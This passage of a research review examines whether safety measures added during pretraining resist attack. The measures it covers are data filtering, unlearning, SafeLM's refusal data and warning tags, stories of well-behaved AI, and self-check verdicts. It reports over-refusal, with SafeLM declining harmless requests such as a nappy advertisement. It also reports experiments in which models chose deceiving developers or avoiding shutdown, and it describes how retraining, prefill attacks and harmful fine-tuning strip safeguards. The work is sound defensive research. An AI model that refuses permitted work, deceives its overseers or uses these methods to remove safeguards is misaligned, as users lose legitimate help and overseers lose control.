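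A guarantee is also possible when a model has a narrow job, such as customer support. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, limit the probability that an attacker can make such a model produce text outside its permitted subject. General-purpose chatbots have no such boundary.

### Possible attacks and affordable ones

A system can be secure even though an attack on it exists. Anyone could eventually find a standard 128-bit encryption key by guessing, but at a trillion guesses a second, the search would take more than five billion billion years on average. Encryption is useful because the known attacks take too much computation to carry out.

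Suppose each attempt to attack a chatbot costs c and succeeds with probability q. If attempts are independent, the average cost of a first success is c/q. At $2 a try, that is $200 when one attempt in a hundred works and $2 million when one in a million does. An impossibility theorem may show that q is above zero, but that alone sets no upper limit on the average cost.

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues gives slightly more information than the others about how much effort an attack takes, because it limits the length of the prompt. They also prove that, under an extra assumption, most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ will work, so an attacker who can imitate P₋ well doesn't have to search through every possible prompt. But none of these theorems sets a minimum effort for attackers, which a developer would need to call a chatbot secure in the way that encryption is. The evidence on effort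 comes from experiments, in which attacks have so far taken experts anywhere from minutes to many hours.

Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the flawed proof. A June 2026 press release from NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating safeguards continuously and limiting the damage when one fails. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have.

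### Does starting earlier avoid the problem?

The mixture theorem applies at any stage of training, including, as Wolf and colleagues note, to models that have had only pretraining. Its formula has no term for when a developer reduced α. If safe examples in pretraining lowered α from one in a million to one in a trillion, the attacker would need only 14 more sentences at β = 1. Early training might instead change the components themselves, or teach the model to recover from harmful text, but the theorem gives no reason to expect either approach to work better early than late.

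A prompt can shift almost all the weight to an ill-behaved component, but that component cannot accurately describe a process the model never learned. A prompt might still get the model to try, but the answer would be wrong or useless. The theorem therefore supports removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data more than it supports teaching good behaviour early.

This escape works only for harm that depends on specialised knowledge. A model can write an insult or a fraudulent email without it, and a developer cannot remove the ordinary programming skills behind a mosaic prompt without making the model much less useful. In the theorem's ideal case, the model has none of the specialised knowledge, but real filtering will miss some passages. The remaining protection then depends on how well the model can piece together what is missing and how hard it is for an attacker to teach it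 the rest.

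## Do safeguards last longer when dangerous knowledge is left out of pretraining?

Open-weight models are the hardest test of this approach, because filters and later patches don't protect downloaded copies, and an attacker can try to train a copy on the knowledge the developer left out.

Researchers measure a safeguard's tamper resistance by how much further training an attacker needs to undo it. They count this training in tokens of text or in steps, where a step is one update to the model's weights.

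### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Researchers often compare new unlearning methods with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which trains a finished model further so that dangerous text produces meaningless activations while other text produces the same activations as before. If h stands for the original activations, h′ for the new ones and u for a fixed random direction, RMU minimises

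‖h′ − c·u‖² on dangerous text + a · ‖h′ − h‖² on other text,

where c sets how far along u the target lies and a sets how much the second part counts. Everything the model reads on the dangerous subject then looks much the same to its later layers. Circuit breaking works on a similar principle but has no fixed target.

Two other teams have measured how quickly retraining reverses RMU. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. After RMU, the model needed retraining on 13 million tokens of biology text to predict such text as well as an untreated model. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens.

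In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) applied RMU to models pretrained without most medical text. In their largest model, this raised the retraining needed to overcome its ignorance of medicine from 0.10 million tokens to 0.15 million. Before retraining, the RMU version had done worse on medical questions than any other version they tested, so a model's apparent ignorance was a poor guide to how long that ignorance would last.

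Tamper-resistant fine-tuning prepares the model for retraining by rehearsing it. The best-known method, TAR, simulates attacks on the model during training and looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ L_danger(A(θ)) ] + λ · L_general(θ).

A(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E averages over many such attacks. L_danger is low if the attacked model still fails on the dangerous subject, L_general is low if the original model keeps its ordinary abilities, and λ balances the two. This resembles adversarial training for images, except that the attacker changes weights instead of pixels.

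In practice TAR has done poorly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) say in *Deep Ignorance* that it is delicate and takes a lot of compute. They cite two earlier evaluations in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. They add that attackers could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often sooner.

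### How "Deep Ignorance" filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, asked whether leaving dangerous material out of pretraining keeps a model ignorant of it for longer. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens from web pages, then on 50 billion more in a phase called annealing, which included more science and more examples of instructions.

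They did not work with real weapons knowledge. Their target was "proxy" knowledge, which consists of harmless facts about subjects such as virology that someone planning a biological attack would also need. The filter had two stages:

1. A language model read 15,231 scientific papers on the target subjects and listed their technical terms. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained. Software searched every training document for them and kept any document with fewer than two.
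2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reviewed the rest and decided which to remove.

The first stage is an ordinary text search, so it takes very little computation, and it cleared more than 90% of the documents. Even with both stages applied to all the data, filtering took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The "strong" filter used only the keyword stage and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter treated the pretraining data the same way, but in the annealing phase it used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents and removed only 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

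In a test set with many biology papers, the keyword stage caught 98% of the target documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The researchers preferred removing too many documents to missing target ones.

### A benchmark that rewards guessing

The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when given the options without the question.

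This makes the ordinary score very hard to interpret. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, much of which could have come from test-taking tricks. The model with the strong filter scored 39.9%, which is lower than a program could have scored just by counting letters, so its score may not reflect much surviving knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly without seeing the question, leaving 868. They also turned many of the questions into completion tasks, in which the model never sees the options together. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjust for length and count the most probable answer as its choice.

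| Model | Multiple choice, easy guesses removed | Completion | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance on the completion tasks. On multiple choice, they still scored roughly ten points above chance. This may be because they kept some of the knowledge, or because the clean-up did not remove every trick for guessing the answers.

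The filter might also have removed examples of exam questions, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. To check, the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra practice on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so practice did not close the gap.

### Retraining the filtered models

The main attack trained each model on WMDP-Bio's collection of 24,453 papers on the target subjects, going through them twice for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. The researchers estimate that these models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with circuit breaking or other safeguards added after pretraining.

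A second attack trained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the target subjects. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Unrelated articles are very unlikely to have taught a model virology, so the circuit-broken model must still have had that knowledge in its weights. This is some of the clearest evidence, in a model of useful size, that a safeguard added after pretraining can hide an ability without removing it.

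Circuit breaking did better on several other tests. The table compares it with filtering, and includes a version combined with latent adversarial training.

| Test | Which did better |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no attack | Circuit breaking |
| Completion, no attack | Filtering, slightly |
| Sixteen example questions and answers in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Automatically found strings | Filtering, on average |
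| Altered activations, multiple choice | Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training |
| Altered activations, completion | Filtering |
| Retraining on biology papers | Filtering, by a wide margin |
| Retraining on unrelated text | Filtering, by a wide margin |
| Passage containing the answer in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Retraining and a passage together | Neither resisted |

Filtering therefore protects best against attackers who can change the weights, while circuit breaking often protects better against those who can only write prompts. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model improved its resistance to attacks that use example questions or altered activations, with similar results elsewhere.

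The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. Training one of the models had taken more than 15,000 chip-hours on a slightly older type of chip. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more.

The researchers expect data to be the main obstacle for an attacker, and point out that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum probably overstates what an attacker would pay, since it includes writing the test questions, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. A dataset about actual weapons would be harder to assemble, and the researchers leave open how much its quality would matter.

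### Does the 300-million-token result hold elsewhere?

Glarou and Jaggi found filtering much easier to undo. They trained models with up to about a billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of all tokens. They then retrained the models on PubMed papers and measured how many tokens each one needed to predict unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model did. With filtering alone, the largest model needed only 100,000 tokens, or about 0.0005% of the amount used in its pretraining. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* had used about 0.06% without eliminating the filter's advantage.

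One experiment measured how well models predict medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. A model that has read only web pages can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, without learning much medicine. Style should help much less with factual questions. The smaller models also had a lower standard to reach, because the unfiltered model they were compared with was weak too.

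However, part of the gap may come from the strength of the attacks. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, that restored each model with the fewest tokens. *Deep Ignorance* used a single low rate in its reported attack. The paper says its attacks were tuned as well as the team could manage, but that such tests can't rule out better ones. So although one set of models withstood an attack of 300 million tokens, another attacker might need far fewer.

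Filtering does not tell a model how to respond to the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi added a second measure that uses some of the removed documents as negative examples:

1. Train on the filtered data as usual for 50 steps.
2. Take one step on the most medical of the removed documents, with the direction of the update reversed, so that the model gets worse at predicting them. This is called gradient ascent.
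3. Repeat until the end of pretraining.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers restored each model. The last column combines filtering with gradient ascent.

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
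| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the dangerous knowledge about 20 times harder to restore in the largest model than filtering alone did, and the model's loss on general text hardly changed. The benefit also grew with model size, although nobody knows whether this continues in models hundreds of times larger. Even the best result, 2.09 million tokens, is modest in absolute terms, since it is about as much text as 16 novels.

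The comparison behind these figures changes the method as well as the timing, so timing alone may not explain why early suppression appears to work better. RMU redirects activations, while gradient ascent makes text less likely. When the researchers changed only the point in pretraining at which suppression started, keeping the number of suppression steps the same, a later start gave more resistance. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting at the beginning multiplied the retraining needed by 13.5, and starting 60% of the way through multiplied it by 16. The early start did less damage to biology and general knowledge. Mixing suppression with ordinary training seems to be what helps, and the results don't support the idea that starting earlier always makes suppression more durable.

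### When the filter makes mistakes

Companies have begun to filter pretraining data too, but they publish little about it. According to OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mention such filtering explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

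In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with and without documents that a classifier had linked to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

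The drop is small, and the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore it, and list this as future work.

Their choice of classifier shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on the filtered data. They tried six approaches and tested most of them on documents written by language models. A large model that followed written instructions did best, and a much smaller one trained on labelled examples came a close second. The large model was too expensive to run on all the data, so they tried using it to double-check what the small one had flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way had slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that the artificial documents used for testing were too unlike real ones.

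Some errors are unavoidable in datasets of this size, which is why Shilov and colleagues tried a method that tolerates them. They let the model learn the unwanted subject, but confine it to a part of the network that they can later delete:

1. Reserve a small share of each layer for the unwanted subject.
2. When a document is clearly about that subject, let it change only the reserved weights.
3. When a document is clearly about something else, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
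4. When the label is uncertain, train the whole network normally.
5. At the end, set all the reserved weights to zero.

The method works because a model tends to store new knowledge in the weights that already hold related knowledge. If a biology article is missed during labelling, training on it mostly changes the reserved weights, so deleting those weights at the end removes most of what the model learned from it. When an ordinary filter misses an article, training on it changes weights throughout the network.

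Shilov and colleagues tested this on small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering lost much of its effect once even a little Spanish got through, whereas confinement weakened more slowly. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, confinement left the models slightly worse at English than filtering did.

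An experiment on Wikipedia compared confinement with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model with confined knowledge and the strictly filtered model both needed 92 million tokens of retraining to recover their knowledge of biology, so confinement was no more durable than strict filtering. It did preserve more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. The Wikipedia model had only 254 million parameters, so the method is still far from commercial use.

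### Knowledge supplied in context

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, because filtering had not affected their ability to read and reason. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even when the summary gave the answer, because that method disrupts the processing of the whole subject.

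An attacker can overcome these defences by combining methods. Every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together, when the team retrained the models on biology papers and then supplied the summaries.

The weakness matters more as models become agents that can search for information themselves. AISI found that models with web access can find and retrieve genetic sequences from online databases, even when the instructions don't name them. However, the models it tested still struggled to assemble complete designs.

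O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, people could look it up without a model, so the model adds little. A study by AISI provides evidence against this. People without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, and those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. But those models could draw on their own knowledge as well as explain, so researchers would have to repeat the study with a filtered model to learn how well filtering protects against an agent with a search engine.

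The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers in two ways, once with errors that a non-expert would miss and once with radical changes, and added the results to the training data for the annealing phase. The false papers seemed to slow retraining slightly, but they gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology test. The papers still contained biology vocabulary, which may have helped the models guess.

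### What legitimate researchers lose

Most documents that a filter removes are written by and for scientists. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics", and two such terms were enough to exclude a document. A model trained without these documents would be a poor assistant for someone developing a vaccine.

The reassuring scores on general tests don't reflect this loss. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the dangerous knowledge being filtered out. In those subjects, the useful knowledge is largely the same knowledge that filtering is meant to remove. Chen and colleagues likewise found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. In the largest model that Glarou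 and Jaggi tested, filtering raised the model's loss by 1.27 on medical questions and by 0.44 on questions about biology, which they wanted to preserve.

Filtering also takes longer to correct than a safeguard classifier like Fable 5's, which Anthropic made less strict on biology within two months. A developer who has filtered out too much must retrain the model itself, at least on the missing text.

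More precise filtering would reduce the loss. *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, but a long article may contain only a few sentences on a dangerous topic. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens suppresses the unwanted ability as well as removing documents does, and preserves more of the wanted ones. Glarou and Jaggi found in their tests that token filtering also took somewhat more retraining to undo than document filtering, though they had tuned it to reduce general performance about as much as suppression did.

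A company that hosts its own model could also keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect it to the model only for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The model's ability to use information in context, a weakness when its weights are open, would then be useful to vaccine researchers. Confinement could achieve something similar if the developer kept a copy of the model from before the deletion for trusted users. Neither arrangement helps users of open weights, because a developer can't limit some of a downloaded model's abilities to trusted users.

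### Skills that come with ordinary training

Hacking knowledge has proved harder to remove than biology knowledge. The Chinese company Moonshot cut cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, which is three months older, had solved 33.3%. The cuts removed less than a fifth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

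The result provides little evidence about filtering in pretraining, because Moonshot removed material only from later stages of training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the growth in hacking ability to security material in the general data for mid-training, the phase that *Deep Ignorance* calls annealing, and to a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both. But the new model seems to build on the same base as Kimi K3, so it would have kept whatever that base learned about security in pretraining.

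Removing material earlier might not have achieved much more, because Moonshot deliberately kept general coding tasks, which teach many of the skills used in hacking. Maier notes that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. Virology is different because the relevant facts appear in a small share of documents and a model can do most other work without them.

Moonshot defends the release partly by comparing it with other models, saying it does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also reports its argument that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Constantin reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% in Moonshot's own test. An attacker could therefore avoid Moonshot's cuts by downloading DeepSeek's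 model, which limits what any one developer can achieve by withholding a skill.

Filtering has also had disappointing results against harms that require no particular knowledge or skill. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed, and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests.

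## Does teaching safe behaviour during pretraining make it last?

Removing harmful text from the pretraining data seems to do little to reduce a model's general willingness to help with harm, so some researchers add text instead. In this approach, called safety pretraining, the model still trains on text about violence, fraud and hatred, but also on material that teaches it how to treat those subjects. Its developers hope that a reluctance to help with harm will be harder to undo if the model learns it early.

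Korbak and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this approach in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored pretraining text by how acceptable people would find it and trained models to take the score into account, so that a developer could later ask for acceptable text. According to *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), these models wrote less toxic text than fine-tuned ones, but they had only around 100 million parameters.

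### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues went much further with SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that they trained on 600 billion tokens. Two classifiers scored web documents from 0 for harmless to 5 for most harmful, and the higher score counted. The treatment depended on the score:

- A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the danger or the history. A web page with a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
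- Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for harmful help and the other refuses and explains why.
- The same dialogues also became articles that teach a moral lesson.

The team also placed a warning tag, a special token with no other use, in passages that the classifiers had marked as unsafe.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model of the same size on the raw web text. Both models then had almost the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and both refused nearly all the harmful requests in four standard tests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, the kind of harmless training that Qi and colleagues had found can weaken refusals by accident. After this, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on the ordinary model and 8.4% on the complete SafeLM system.

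The team also built the system up one ingredient at a time and repeated the test after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, with rewritten harmful documents | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Complete system, with warning tags | 8.4% |

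Training on only the safest documents left the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. In their figures, the moral lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten documents, although they describe the lessons as the largest gain. An ingredient added late may appear to have less effect because the earlier ones have already lowered the rate.

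### How the warning tag steers an answer

The tags fill about 5% of the positions in an unsafe passage, at random, and never appear in safe text. The model learns to predict them just as it predicts words. In the middle of harmful text it should therefore give the tag a probability of around 5%, and elsewhere almost zero. SafeBeam, a method of generating text, uses this probability as a danger signal:

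1. Keep several unfinished versions of the answer, and extend each one with its most probable next tokens.
2. For every extended version, calculate the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the versions that the model considers most likely overall, and repeat.

Suppose four versions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the tag's probability after each is 4%, 0.2%, 0.1% and 3%. SafeBeam drops the first and last versions, even though the first was the most likely, and continues from the other two. It only compares the versions with one another, so if all of them are dangerous, it still continues from the half where the tag is less likely.

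SafeBeam has to run every time the model writes an answer, and later tests kept ten versions of the answer going at once. Someone who downloads the weights can switch to ordinary sampling. Part of SafeLM's protection is therefore as easy to remove as a filter, although the model learned the underlying signal in pretraining.

Maini and colleagues tested whether the tags had to come early by introducing them to an ordinary model only in post-training. After the mathematics training, attacks on this model succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining text. But this model was also trained on far fewer tags, and its pretraining included none of the rewritten documents or refusal dialogues.

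### Ability and over-refusal

Safety pretraining did not make the model noticeably less capable. Across nine standard tests, the model trained on rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons averaged 42.9%, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on raw text.

SafeLM is a weak model, but the safety text doesn't appear to be the reason. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeLM averaged 27.4% on four tests, while SmolLM2, a public model with the same design, averaged 48.0%. But SmolLM2 is a different baseline from the raw-text model that Maini and colleagues trained themselves. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, SmolLM2 scored 49.6% and the raw-text model scored 27.4%, which was slightly below its safety-pretrained counterparts.

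The evidence on over-refusal is less favourable. In their introduction, Maini and colleagues mention a modest loss of helpfulness, but they report none in their test of 300 harmless requests that look suspicious. *Beyond Safe Data* reports a test on 300 everyday requests, in which SafeLM gave a cooperative answer 88.7% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model with standard safety training. SafeLM refused to write an advertisement for nappies. It also refused to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, partly on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. A model trained on many refusals may learn to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

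### When should the safety text start?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using SafeLM's design and data. They trained one model with the interventions from the start. They trained two others on only safe documents for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, then introduced the interventions, and trained a fourth on only safe documents throughout.

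The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Automatically found attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four before post-training. This is consistent with the earlier finding that removing harmful text can backfire. That model had also learned fewer facts than the model trained with interventions from the start, answering 6.0% of trivia questions correctly compared with 12.7%.

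Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once its language ability is stable, and that very early lessons might teach only crude rules. They also hypothesise that SafeBeam benefits from tags throughout training because it relies on an accurate danger signal, which improves with practice. Consistent with this, a linear probe separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in the activations of models that had seen the tags from the start.

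The researchers acknowledge that the experiment varied the amount of safety text as well as its timing. A model that starts the interventions 60% of the way through pretraining trains with them for 240 billion tokens instead of 600 billion. The researchers reply that more safety text did not consistently make models safer, so timing must matter too. That is reasonable, but the differences could also come from chance. The error bars cover repeated sampling from the same models, not repeated pretraining, and two identical training runs can produce somewhat different models.

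All three schedules also kept including safety text until pretraining ended, so none of them tested whether safe behaviour taught only at the beginning would last through hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text. A strong claim for early training would predict that it does.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text also contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction villains to research papers about deceptive models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns from these descriptions how an AI is supposed to behave. The paper focused more on "misaligned" choices by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown, than on misuse by people.

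Researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text mixed with about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one model and behaving well for the other. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.

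| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the artificial documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to scenarios that no synthetic document had covered. Many of the good stories describe an AI that considers a harmful option and rejects it. The filtered model's training data contained almost no such situations.

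The gap persisted after all four models had the same post-training, on more than two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The advantage also persisted after later harmless fine-tuning. But training on good stories did not prevent "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways.

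This is good evidence that pretraining can affect behaviour after post-training, but it doesn't show that post-training is too late. The safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic content, rather than deception or the pursuit of power. The experiment therefore compared a model trained on billions of tokens about the behaviour in question with a model whose safety training barely covered it.

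The same team tested timing more directly in another experiment. They trained the ordinary model, after its pretraining, on another billion tokens, half of them from good stories. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many stories spread over the whole of pretraining. Before post-training, the late stories had the larger effect. So a developer could get most of the benefit by training a finished base model on a small amount of extra text, without repeating a pretraining run that took about 20,000 chip-hours.

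Training on the good stories lowered scores on general tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The scenarios were short and offered only two answers, so they measured which action the model predicts an AI assistant would take. A model that works as an agent for hours might act differently.

### Teaching a model to check its own text

SafeLM's tags appear at random in unsafe passages, sometimes before the harmful part. *Beyond Safe Data* proposes a more regular scheme that teaches the model to pause and judge what it has just written. The researchers split pretraining documents into segments of up to 100 words, and a small classifier added a verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. They also added an end-of-text marker after each "unsafe" verdict to teach the model to stop there. Over 100 billion tokens, the model would have seen hundreds of millions of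 verdicts.

The study added verdicts during pretraining, post-training, both or neither, which separates the effects of the two stages better than most studies do. The table shows how often a model with 1.7 billion parameters gave harmful answers.

| Verdicts in | Attack supplies the start of a harmful answer | Attack adds an automatically found string |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
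| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Including verdicts only in pretraining gave no protection, apparently because post-training without them taught the model a different way of answering. Most of the improvement came from including them in post-training. Adding them to pretraining as well stopped more than half of the attacks that still succeeded. The model trained with verdicts in both stages recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the model that had them only in post-training, and it was less likely to stop giving verdicts under attack.

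When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, the early verdicts also lasted longer in models that had learned them during pretraining than in models that had learned them only in post-training, where they faded quickly. But this test assumed that the attacker was a customer of a company that controlled the fine-tuning. The company could mix 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out both measures. Without them, harmful answers rose from 7.0% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning, and from zero to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning.

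The same researchers built an artificial world of invented drugs to show why safe text may not be enough. Models were allowed to learn that a drug causes heart failure, since a patient might ask about side effects, but were supposed to refuse to name a drug that would cause it. The researchers removed every sentence that went from a harmful outcome to a drug. A small model still gave forbidden answers 30.6% of the time when an attacker supplied the start of the reply, because it had learned to reverse such facts from harmless examples. Rewriting the sentences as warnings instead of removing them did no better, at 43.0%.

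Removing all mention of harmful outcomes stopped nearly all these attacks, but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. With regular verdicts, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time and accuracy was 75.0%. The invented world is far simpler than medicine, but the experiment shows how a model can acquire a harmful ability that no document taught it directly.

### Can harmful text make a model safer?

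Some evidence suggests that a model becomes easier to correct if it first learns what bad behaviour looks like. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with toxic text, argues, in Tice and colleagues' summary, that more examples of unwanted behaviour early in training make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If a model has a clear internal representation of toxicity, developers can suppress that representation.

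Tice and colleagues also found a similar pattern. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI behaviour was the most misaligned before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. It still did worse than the model trained on stories of good behaviour. These results are evidence against the idea that unwanted behaviour learned in pretraining always resists later correction, but they don't show that the correction would survive an attacker who retrains the model.

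O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text gave little benefit against retraining on harmful examples. They tested two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one pretrained on raw text and the other on filtered text, both with ordinary post-training. The attack retrained the models with five passes through 3,900 harmful examples. In another test, the filtered model was substantially more vulnerable when the prompt contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking was effective on these models.

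However, the filtered model was trained without SafeLM's rewritten text, refusal dialogues, moral lessons or tags. Maini and colleagues had already found that filtering alone did more harm than good. The attacks confirm that result but don't test the complete SafeLM method.

### Passing safety on to a finished model

Shang and colleagues tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to models that had ordinary pretraining. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answers to prompts from SafeLM's safety data. At each position, SafeLM acts as a teacher and supplies the probabilities it would give to the next token. Training then minimises

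Σ D(p‖q),

where p is the student's distribution over the next token, q is the teacher's, the sum runs over positions in the answer, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Qi and colleagues used to compare models. If the student gives a harmful word a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 0.1%, that word adds 0.2 × ln(200), or about 1.06, to the total. A word with the same probability in both adds nothing. Ordinary instruction training runs alongside, so that the student keeps its other abilities.

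The researchers tested several versions on SmolLM2, measuring attack success before and after a single pass through the mathematics data.

| How the model acquired its safety | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
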